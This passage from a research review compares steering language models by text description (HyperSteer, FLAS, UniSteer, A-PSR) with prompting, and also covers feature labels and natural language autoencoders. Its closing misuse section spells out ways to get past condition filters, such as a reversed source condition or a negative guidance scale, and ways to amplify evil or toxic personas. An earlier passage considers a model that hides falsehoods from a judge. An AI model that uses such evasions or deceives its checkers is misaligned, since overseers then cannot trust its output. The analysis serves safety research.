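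Another feature, "references to coffee", was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. The unedited model wrote "coffin", while the edited one used words such as "casket", so the edit had suppressed a string of letters but not the concept of a coffin. They found similar problems with a "Morocco" feature that responded to "morsel" and "morals", and with a feature for exposure to hazards that also responded to photographic exposure.

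In these cases, the feature's activity and its steering effect agree, and only the label is wrong. In others, steering has an unexpected effect. Slightly strengthening a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the model named tennis only at twice that strength. At all three strengths tested, a pigeon feature led the model to name the American robin as an example of a bird.

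Labels can also fail to distinguish between features. Five features in layer 18 have labels about coffee, each with a different emphasis, such as cafés or cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms for each label, including "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for café culture. Only two of the five lists activated the intended feature more strongly than the other four features. Three features in different layers share the label "references to coffee", yet they respond to different tokens and have different effects.

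Some of these errors come from the labelling method. A model that is given only the passages where a feature is most active has no information about what the feature does elsewhere. One feature labelled as being about climate change was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so their study shows that bad labels are easy to find but not how common they are. The errors matter most to people who search the labels for a feature to steer with. The errors largely don't affect users of HyperSteer and FLAS, because these systems learn from text about coffee and never use the coffee feature.

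### Features that detect and features that cause

Even an accurate label may describe only what a feature detects. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured detection and causation separately. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction would favour most if the model converted it straight into output. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they ran the model on the words "In my experience,", strengthened the feature, and calculated

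(1 − r/V) × p

for the highest-ranked token on the list. Here r is the token's rank, p is its probability, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in this quantity over the unedited model. It is high only if the feature makes one of its own tokens very likely.

A feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of nearly zero. Strengthening it had no visible effect on the topic until the model began to repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With this feature strengthened by a suitable amount, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

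Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and few scored high on both measures. Features in the first half of the layers mostly detected tokens, and those in the last third mostly promoted them. Features in between tended to score low on both, perhaps because they perform intermediate computation not directly connected to particular tokens.

On AxBench, removing features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average for Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which is roughly true relative to the scores Wu and colleagues had published (0.191 and 0.140), but the unfiltered features in Arad and colleagues' own experiments already scored higher than those. The filtered averages also leave out the concepts whose features were removed, so filtering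 does not help a user who wants one of those concepts.

The distinction helps to explain why directions that detect AxBench concepts well often steer badly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly finds, for several steering methods and tasks, that the features that correlate best with a behaviour are not the best set for producing it. However, the output score suits features that promote particular words. A feature for tact might change many words slightly and receive a low score even if it steered well.

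### Predicting which features steer

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from the SAE alone how hard a feature would be to steer. For each feature, they found the lowest tested steering strength that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. They compared this strength with the feature's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours in the SAE.

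Features with close neighbours tended to need less strength. The rank correlation (−1 would be a perfect prediction) was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, but only −0.29 at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and −0.22 at layer 23 of Llama-3.1-8B. Geometry is useful for choosing which features to try first, but it can't replace a search for the right strength.

Khan and colleagues' explanation is that steering one feature also moves its neighbours. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.6, an edit of 5 along one of them is also an edit of 3 along the other. When both encourage refusal, their effects add up. The easiest features to steer may therefore also be the least specific. The researchers measured only refusal, so it is unknown what else the neighbours changed.

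Its results also illustrate the identification problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, all 300 features chosen for their association with the safety prompts reached the refusal threshold at some strength. So if a text condition such as "Refuse harmful requests." makes the model refuse more often, we cannot tell from the refusals alone which of these features the edit used.

### New words for concepts

Some concepts may have no good description in ordinary language. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, deal with this by teaching a model a new word. They add a token to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B and put it in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer." Training adjusts only this token's starting vector, so that the request produces responses with the desired property.

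They then ask the model what the new word means. To test a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measure whether it has the same effect. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's normal responses and the training responses each version closed.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
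| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A single synonym loses most of the effect, while a long description usually keeps nearly all of it. The exception is frequent use of the word "like", which the descriptions mostly missed. The model failed to describe this concept adequately, but an adequate description must have existed, because Hewitt and colleagues created the training responses for every concept in the table by giving another model written instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash also helped produce the long descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to a questionnaire.

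In one experiment, Hewitt and colleagues used a concept that has no everyday name, which they call "likely". A response counts as likely if Gemini assigns it a higher average probability than a reference response. Gemma produced likely responses 66.7% of the time when the prompt contained the new word, compared with 28.1% when it contained five examples instead. They did not compare the word with a written description, so the result shows only that the word worked better than examples.

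The new word may also have come to mean something simpler. Of the responses to "likely", 62.8% were also short. The new word for "short" produced likely responses 72.2% of the time, a higher rate than for "likely" itself. Hewitt and colleagues argue that brevity is not the whole explanation, because requests for answers both numerical and likely produced short ones only 3.9% of the time. However, only 24.4% of those answers were likely. Much of the word's meaning may therefore be brevity, just as "Be helpful." could come to mean length.

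Words can also affect a model in ways people would not expect. After Gemma had learned a new word for single-sentence answers, it gave "lack" as a synonym. Asking the model for "a lack answer" reduced the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. A condition may therefore work for reasons that have little to do with its ordinary meaning.

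### Activations turned into text and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) offer another way to measure what words leave out. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and another to reconstruct the activation from that text. They name HyperSteer as the closest precedent for the reconstructor, since both turn text into a vector. The measure of success is

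fraction of variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error) / (mean squared distance from the average activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variance was missing. Some of this loss must come from imperfect training and the limit of under 500 tokens per description, so it does not measure what language can express in principle. The missing part may matter more or less to the model's behaviour than its size suggests. Still, these descriptions are far longer than "Be helpful.", and compressing them to two or three sentences lowered the score substantially. However, a text condition only needs to specify a change, which is easier than describing a whole activation.

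The reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the meaning of the descriptions. Paraphrasing them, translating them into French or shuffling their bullet points made the reconstructions only slightly worse. Editing the descriptions can also steer the model. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the NLA's description of one activation suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time, with some strange endings. Such a vector might only promote the word "mouse", so they also tested changing "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a task that rewarded even numbers. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not mention them.

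A false description can still be good enough to reconstruct the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims about the input text in the descriptions, especially about details. One description of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that does not appear in the passage. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training method allows this because the text only has to identify the activation, much as a serial number identifies a car without describing it. They note a similar weakness in SAE labels. Researchers check a label by how well it predicts a feature's activity, and a label can pass this check even if it names something that merely accompanies the real cause.

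The evidence at least partly supports them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a closely related system by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better. The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an even clearer case, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B whose training began with deliberately implausible statements. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as normal NLAs did, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

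With ordinary training, the descriptions contain real information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B could identify hidden attributes of a text, such as the native language of someone writing in English. For almost every phrasing of the question, it was more accurate with NLA descriptions of a few activations than with the text itself. Descriptions can also lead to discoveries that researchers confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. These mentions led the researchers to faulty training data in which only the prompts had been translated into English.

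### When the right behaviour is enough

One could argue that this mismatch does not matter for control. If "Be concise." makes answers concise, the user has what they wanted, whichever feature the edit changed. Ronge and colleagues defend a version of this view, comparing steering to medicine, where regulators approve a drug on evidence of its effects and side effects, without a complete account of how it works. They think reliable control of the output matters more for AI safety than interpreting the internal state.

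This is a good answer when the output itself is the goal and somebody can check it. A writer who wants a pirate voice or a company that wants shorter replies does not need to know which feature produced them. But the tests still have to resemble the intended use, and AxBench tries each concept on only a few everyday instructions. An edit that makes answers helpful by making them longer could pass such a test and then fail users who need a quick correction.

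The reply is weaker when the behaviour is hard to observe. Suppose a developer steers a model with "Be honest." and it stops saying things that a judge recognises as false. The edit may have made the model more honest, or it may only have changed the model's wording so that the judge no longer notices the falsehoods. The model could give the same answers to the tested questions in both cases but very different answers to questions nobody can check.

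Successful steering cannot by itself establish that a description correctly interprets an activation. An auditor who reports that a model "represents deception", for example, is making a claim about the model's internal state that needs further evidence. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) points out that an edit can change the answer without recreating an activation that the model would compute naturally. Knowing the mechanism would also help users predict the effect of combining edits, since two edits that both rely on length could overshoot together.

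### Tests that could distinguish the cases

Several tests could show whether an edit for "Be helpful." relies on length or agreement:

| Test | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Compare the edit with those for "Solve the user's problem." and "Give a long, agreeable answer." | It is closer to the edit for a long, agreeable answer |
| Matched confounds | Ask questions whose best answer is short and contradicts the user | Answers become longer or more agreeable, but less useful |
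| Ablation | Remove the directions for length and agreement from the edit | Answers are no longer more useful than without steering |
| Independent probes | Train probes for all three attributes on separate, balanced data and apply them to the edited activations | Length or agreement changes more than usefulness |

The paraphrase test is the easiest to run, but it is not enough on its own. Every paraphrase of "Be helpful." could lead to the same confounded edit if the training data never separated the attributes. Paraphrases might also disagree because of the condition encoder, even if the steering network had learned the right concept.

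The rival explanations can be tested with prompts for which they predict different answers. For example, if a user writes "17 × 6 is 112, right?", a useful answer is "No, it's 102." An edit that mainly captured length and agreement would instead make the model more likely to confirm the mistake at length. The test needs no access to the model's internal states, so it would work equally well for prompt steering.

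For the ablation, let e be the edit and u a direction of length 1 that represents long answers. The reduced edit is

e' = e − (e·u)u

In the earlier example, e = (1, 0.5, 0.3) and u = (0, 1, 0), so e' = (1, 0, 0.3). If the answers are still more useful than the unedited ones, length was not essential. In a real model, u has to be found, and a direction that only detects long answers may be the wrong one to remove, so it would be worth checking first that steering along u changes length.

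Probes have the same weakness, because an edit can change a probe's reading without affecting the answer. They are most informative alongside measurements of the text. If the usefulness probe's reading and human ratings of usefulness both rise while the answer's length stays the same, length is unlikely to explain the rise, though untested confounds still could.

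## Whether steering by description improves on prompting

A user who wants a concise answer can write "Be concise" in the prompt. Making an internal edit from the same words takes extra training and access to the model's weights, so it is only worthwhile if it does something the prompt cannot. In AxBench (Wu et al., 2025), prompting beat every activation steering method tested. On Gemma-2-2B it scored 0.731, compared with 0.509 for ReFT-r1, the best of those methods. On Gemma-2-9B the scores were 1.075 and 0.630. Prompting also did slightly better than full fine-tuning on examples of each concept, which scored 0.714 on the smaller model.

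### Claims to match or beat prompting

Sun and colleagues describe HyperSteer in their abstract as "on par" with prompting. Jin and colleagues call FLAS the first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. The table gives the AxBench scores behind both claims. Prompting needs no training on concepts, so its two scores for each model differ only because the test concepts differ.

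| Method | Seen, Gemma-2-2B | Unseen, Gemma-2-2B | Seen, Gemma-2-9B | Unseen, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

It is fair to call HyperSteer "on par" with prompting on descriptions it saw in training. On unseen descriptions, it reaches only 80% of prompting's score on the smaller model and 86% on the larger one. The unseen descriptions matter more, because the attraction of steering by description is that users can write their own.

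FLAS clearly beats prompting on Gemma-2-2B, but its lead of 0.022 on unseen descriptions with Gemma-2-9B is too small to mean much. The two scores also come from different held-out concepts. On the smaller model, Jin and colleagues found that the average for a random sample of 100 concepts can differ by more than 0.03 from the average for all 500. FLAS also needs a lot of training data. On Gemma-2-2B, it overtook prompting only somewhere between about 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts.

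Part of FLAS's lead on the smaller model comes from prompting's failures. In one example, the model had to answer a question about caring for a wooden table while expressing the concept "numbers and their related formatting in data representation". GPT-4o-mini had written a long steering prompt that asked for references to numerical precision, data types and charts. The prompted Gemma-2-2B compared looking after the table to "a number's precise digits", and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. FLAS numbered the steps, recommended a humidity of 30–50%, and received a 2. Jin and colleagues chose this example to show FLAS succeeding where prompting fails, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. But a small model may well struggle with such an odd instruction, and a larger one should follow it better. Prompting's score on unseen concepts rises by 0.33 from the 2B to the 9B model, while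 FLAS's rises by only 0.10.

### Side effects in SteerScope

SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, looks for many kinds of damage that the AxBench score misses. It compares 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, including two forms of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning. UniSteer is not among them. Of its 15 metrics, one measures how well a method expresses the concept, one measures transfer to other languages, and two measure dependence on training data. The other eleven are for side effects:

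- relevance and fluency of the answer
- general knowledge, language understanding and mathematics
- compliance with formatting instructions that a program can check
- truthfulness, and two measures of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones

For each side effect, Yang and colleagues subtract the steered model's score from the unsteered model's and divide by the range of the scale, reversing the sign where a lower score is better. They then average the eleven results to get a composite side effect. For example, if fluency falls from 1.8 to 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 2 and mathematical accuracy falls from 50% to 40%, the losses are 0.2 and 0.1. If nothing else changes, the composite is 0.3/11, or about 0.03.

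On both models, no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompt steering without also having a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, one of the strongest methods, trains an edit to imitate the effect of a prompt (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026, *Steer Like the LLM*). It raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

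The result hardly depends on weighting all eleven side effects equally. Yang and colleagues recalculated the composite with a million random sets of weights. In at least 99.8% of them, no other method beat prompt steering on both concept expression and side effects. When they concentrated the weight on a few metrics, the figure was still 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

This finding is weaker than "prompting is best", because several steering methods bring out the concept more strongly than prompt steering does, and someone who needs that may accept the damage. The average also hides the fact that the methods rank differently on different metrics, especially on the smaller model. Still, the finding undermines the claim that steering has overtaken prompting, since a method can score best on AxBench while doing damage that AxBench does not measure.

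### The same words in a prompt

Prompt steering has an advantage in these comparisons because another language model expands each concept into a full set of instructions, while HyperSteer and FLAS receive only the short description. Yang and colleagues also tested a simpler prompt that inserts the description into one fixed sentence, telling the model to include related content even if it makes no sense. This is the closest test of whether a description works better in the prompt or as an edit to the model's internal states.

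The next table shows how much each method raised the AxBench score above the unsteered model's across 50 concepts. The figures for other languages are averages over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | 2B, English | 2B, other languages | 9B, English | 9B, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 0.844 | 0.846 | 1.028 | 0.978 |
| One-sentence prompt | 0.601 | 0.591 | 0.985 | 0.848 |
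| HyperSteer | 0.584 | 0.335 | 0.913 | 0.698 |
| FLAS | 0.615 | 0.262 | 0.854 | 0.597 |
| A-PSR | 0.947 | 0.867 | 1.180 | 1.134 |

In English, the one-sentence prompt does about as well as HyperSteer and FLAS on the smaller model and better on the larger one, and it needs no training. In this test, passing the description through a trained steering network gave no advantage over typing it into the prompt.

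Prompts, like steering, can strengthen a concept while reducing relevance. On Gemma-2-9B, the one-sentence prompt raised the concept rating by 1.45 points, compared with 1.08 for prompt steering and 1.41 for A-PSR, but it reduced relevance by 0.51 points. A blunter prompt may therefore produce some of the extra effect that steering seems to offer.

### Whether the comparison is fair to FLAS and HyperSteer

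In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues trained every method except full fine-tuning on 500 concepts. HyperSteer and FLAS were designed to train on many more, and their best published results come from about 16,000. In Jin and colleagues' own tests, FLAS trained on 500 concepts does worse than prompting on unseen descriptions. Training on only 500 concepts doesn't hurt methods that learn a separate vector for each concept, because each vector learns from its own concept's examples.

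Yang and colleagues also gave HyperSteer's network only four layers, but that probably matters less. In the ten-concept test by Sun and colleagues, using 4 layers instead of 20 lowered the scores by less than 0.03.

SteerScope tests the systems on concepts they saw in training, which is easier than following a new description from a user. It also picks each method's strength using the same English tests that it reports, which favours methods with an adjustable strength. The results are good evidence about shared steering models trained on a few hundred concepts, but they do not show that FLAS trained on 16,000 concepts would lose to prompting or have side effects as large. Repeating the test with the published full-size training set would settle this.

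### Switching languages

Yang and colleagues tested transfer by using the same instructions in English and the four other languages, with the strength they had chosen for English. Retention is the gain in AxBench score in the other languages divided by the gain in English. For FLAS on Gemma-2-2B, retention is 0.43 (0.262/0.615). HyperSteer's retention is 0.57 and prompt steering's is 1.00.

HyperSteer and FLAS lose their effect in different ways. FLAS's gain in concept expression falls from 1.061 to 0.465 points. HyperSteer expresses the concept as strongly as before, but its answers get worse. Its loss of relevance grows from 0.34 to 0.72 points, and its loss of fluency from 0.16 to 0.45.

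FLAS edits each token according to its activation, but this cannot fully explain its poor transfer, because A-PSR does the same and has a retention of 0.92. A-PSR changes only the strength of a fixed direction in each layer. FLAS may transfer worse because it can also change the direction, which gives it more ways to go wrong on unfamiliar text.

The problem is smaller on Gemma-2-9B, where retention is 0.70 for FLAS, 0.76 for HyperSteer and 0.95 for prompt steering. More training concepts might help, but English-only examples would not teach the network what activations look like in other languages.

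### Training an edit to imitate a prompt

A prompt also changes the model's activations, and researchers can measure the change. Heyman and Vandeputte first have a model answer a question with an instruction in the prompt, such as one to be sycophantic. They then run the model over that answer twice, with and without the instruction, and subtract one set of activations from the other, token by token.

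The differences vary greatly in size. The instruction has a strong effect at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could become more or less sycophantic, but hardly any effect at many other tokens. A fixed steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere, so it is a poor copy of a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte instead use the edit

h' = h + α × max(0, w·h + b) × z

where z is a learned direction, α sets the overall strength, and w and b determine how strongly to steer each token. Suppose that z = (0, 1), w = (1, −1), b = 0 and α = 1. An activation of (3, 1) gives a strength of 3 − 1 = 2, so the edit moves it to (3, 3). An activation of (1, 2) gives −1, which the formula replaces with 0, so the edit leaves it alone.

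A-PSR applies such an edit in every layer. Its most successful version is trained to minimise the squared difference between the edited activations and those that the prompt produces. For personality traits, Heyman and Vandeputte train only on prompted answers that are coherent and clearly show the trait, so the edit can become more reliable than the prompt.

A-PSR can imitate a prompt very closely. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, it matched the prompt's activations from layer 10 onwards more closely than a paraphrase of the prompt did. So for this trait, most of the prompt's effect seems equivalent to adding one direction per layer at the right tokens.

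On AxBench, A-PSR scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. It scored higher because the answers expressed the concept more strongly, but the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant. This fits the later SteerScope results, in which A-PSR also scored higher than prompt steering but had more side effects.

Heyman and Vandeputte also tested evil, sycophancy and hallucination, the traits in UniSteer's Persona test. They compared trait scores with coherence held at the level prompting reached. A-PSR averaged 92.5 to prompting's 91.5 on Llama-3.2-3B, 96.4 to 95.7 on Llama-3.1-8B, and 83.9 to 71.6 on Qwen2.5-7B.

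The Qwen result is the closest thing to a prompting baseline for UniSteer, which scored 81.75 on the same model and traits. UniSteer may therefore be stronger than prompting here. However, Shi and colleagues only required coherence above 40 out of 100, and the prompted answers averaged much higher. UniSteer might not outscore prompting at equal coherence.

Prompts still work better for more detailed instructions. The table shows the percentage of the time each model followed formatting instructions. For this test, Heyman and Vandeputte got better results by training the edits to make the right answers more likely, without matching activations. The last column gives results for combining the written instruction with an edit in a single layer.

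| Model | Written instruction | A-PSR alone | Instruction and edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 | 68.7 | 83.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 | 61.1 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 | 71.9 | 93.1 |

Some of these instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write, and a single trained direction cannot specify that number. Using both steering and prompting works best on every model, though it lowers coherence by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100.

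A-PSR does not accept new descriptions. Each concept needs its own prompt, examples and training, which shared steering models are meant to avoid. But a shared model like FLAS could learn to reproduce the activation changes that a prompt with the same description causes, as A-PSR does, instead of imitating responses written by GPT-4o-mini. This would be worth trying because A-PSR transfers well between languages.

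### Adjustable strength

The clearest practical advantage of steering is that users can adjust its strength numerically, for example by changing FLAS's flow time from 1 to 1.5 or halving a steering vector. The nearest equivalent in a prompt is a phrase such as "slightly more formal", and the user has to guess how much it will change the output.

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) compared steering with prompting for controlling summaries. They used difference-of-means vectors made from 100 pairs of texts, so their results bear only indirectly on steering by description. They scored the sentiment of Llama-3.2-1B's news summaries from −1 to 1. A neutral prompt gave −0.08, and a request for an optimistic summary gave 0.27. Steering gave 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2.

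Steering above a strength of about 2 lowered the quality of the summaries. The models first invented facts that suited the requested sentiment, then began to repeat words associated with it. Prompting had almost no effect on quality. A user who turns up the strength may not notice the invented facts, because the summary can still read well before the repetition starts.

Combining steering with prompting again worked best. With Gemma 3 12B, steering at a strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted the average sentiment by about 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same shift. Moderate steering can therefore reinforce a prompt without being strong enough to make the text break down.

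Braun and colleagues tested 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Steering gave stronger control than prompting on the small models, but the two were about equal on the large ones because prompting improved more with size. FLAS's shrinking lead on AxBench fits this pattern. The comparisons for HyperSteer and FLAS cover only small models, so they probably overstate the advantage steering would have on larger ones.

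Another possible advantage is that users cannot argue with an edit or ask the model to ignore it. Sun and colleagues mention jailbreaks and forgotten instructions as weaknesses of prompting. However, AxBench uses single, ordinary requests, so HyperSteer's scores on it don't measure whether an edit would resist these problems better than a prompt. A test could put the same requirement in either the system prompt or an edit, then have users try to talk the model out of it over a long conversation.

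### Computing cost and access to weights

Prompting requires little beyond having the model process extra tokens. Jin and colleagues point out that AxBench's version also has a less obvious requirement, a call to GPT-4o-mini to write the prompt for each concept, which makes it depend on a more capable model. The one-sentence prompt doesn't need this call.

FLAS slows the model throughout the answer. With Gemma-2-2B on one A100 graphics processor, a 128-token answer takes about 6.6 seconds instead of 4.4. On Gemma-2-9B, the slowdown is 39%, and Jin and colleagues expect to reduce it to about 20% with better software.

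HyperSteer avoids this slowdown, but it needs memory for a second network about as large as the target model. For Gemma-2-9B, that network has 9.2 billion parameters, while FLAS's trainable block has 255 million. UniSteer is likely to be slower than either because each edit takes many runs of its network.

Steering by description also requires training a separate steering network for each target model, while a prompt can usually be reused with few changes. Shared steering models need examples as well. In a test by Yang and colleagues on 50 concepts, with only 24 training examples for each, FLAS raised the AxBench score on Gemma-2-2B by 0.05 and HyperSteer raised it by 0.25. Prompt steering, which needs no examples, raised it by 0.79.

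All activation steering requires access to the model's internals, so someone who can only send text to a model through a company's service can prompt it but cannot edit its activations. The company could offer steering itself, and would then control which descriptions it accepts.

### Misuse and safeguards

An interface that accepts "Be harmless." can also accept "Be evil.", and UniSteer's training corpus includes "Be evil." as a condition. Its Persona test also gives higher scores for causing evil, sycophantic and hallucinated answers. Shi and colleagues use these traits to measure control, and they acknowledge that the same mechanism could amplify deception or harmful personas.

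How much steering by description adds to existing risks depends on what people can already do with a prompt. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests, written instructions alone produced high average scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in small open models. Steering adds more where safety training makes a model resist the prompt. Braun and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B became much more toxic at moderate steering strengths only when they combined the vector with a prompt asking for toxicity. A vector alone usually needed strengths that badly damaged the text. A shared steering model would make such attacks easier, because the attacker would not have to collect examples or train a vector.

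Shi and colleagues suggest three safeguards for future releases: restricting unsafe target conditions, filtering the text of conditions, and checking the edited model's answers with safety classifiers or human reviewers. They report no tests of these safeguards. Sun and colleagues recommend audits and human oversight for HyperSteer, also without testing them.

A filter that checks only the target condition would be easy to evade in UniSteer, which also takes a source condition and moves the activation away from it. An attacker could enter "Be harmless." as the source and something innocent as the target. An attacker could also enter "Be harmless." as the target with a negative guidance scale, which pushes the activation away from the target and might make the answers more harmful. A service would therefore have to check both conditions and limit the guidance scale, and even then an unusual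 wording might get past the filter and produce a harmful edit.

Checking the answers is more robust because it does not depend on how the attacker obtained them. It would also catch accidental harm, which matters because steering towards an innocent topic can change how a model responds to harmful requests. But neither kind of safeguard works against someone who runs an open model and its steering network on their own computer, because they can remove the checks.
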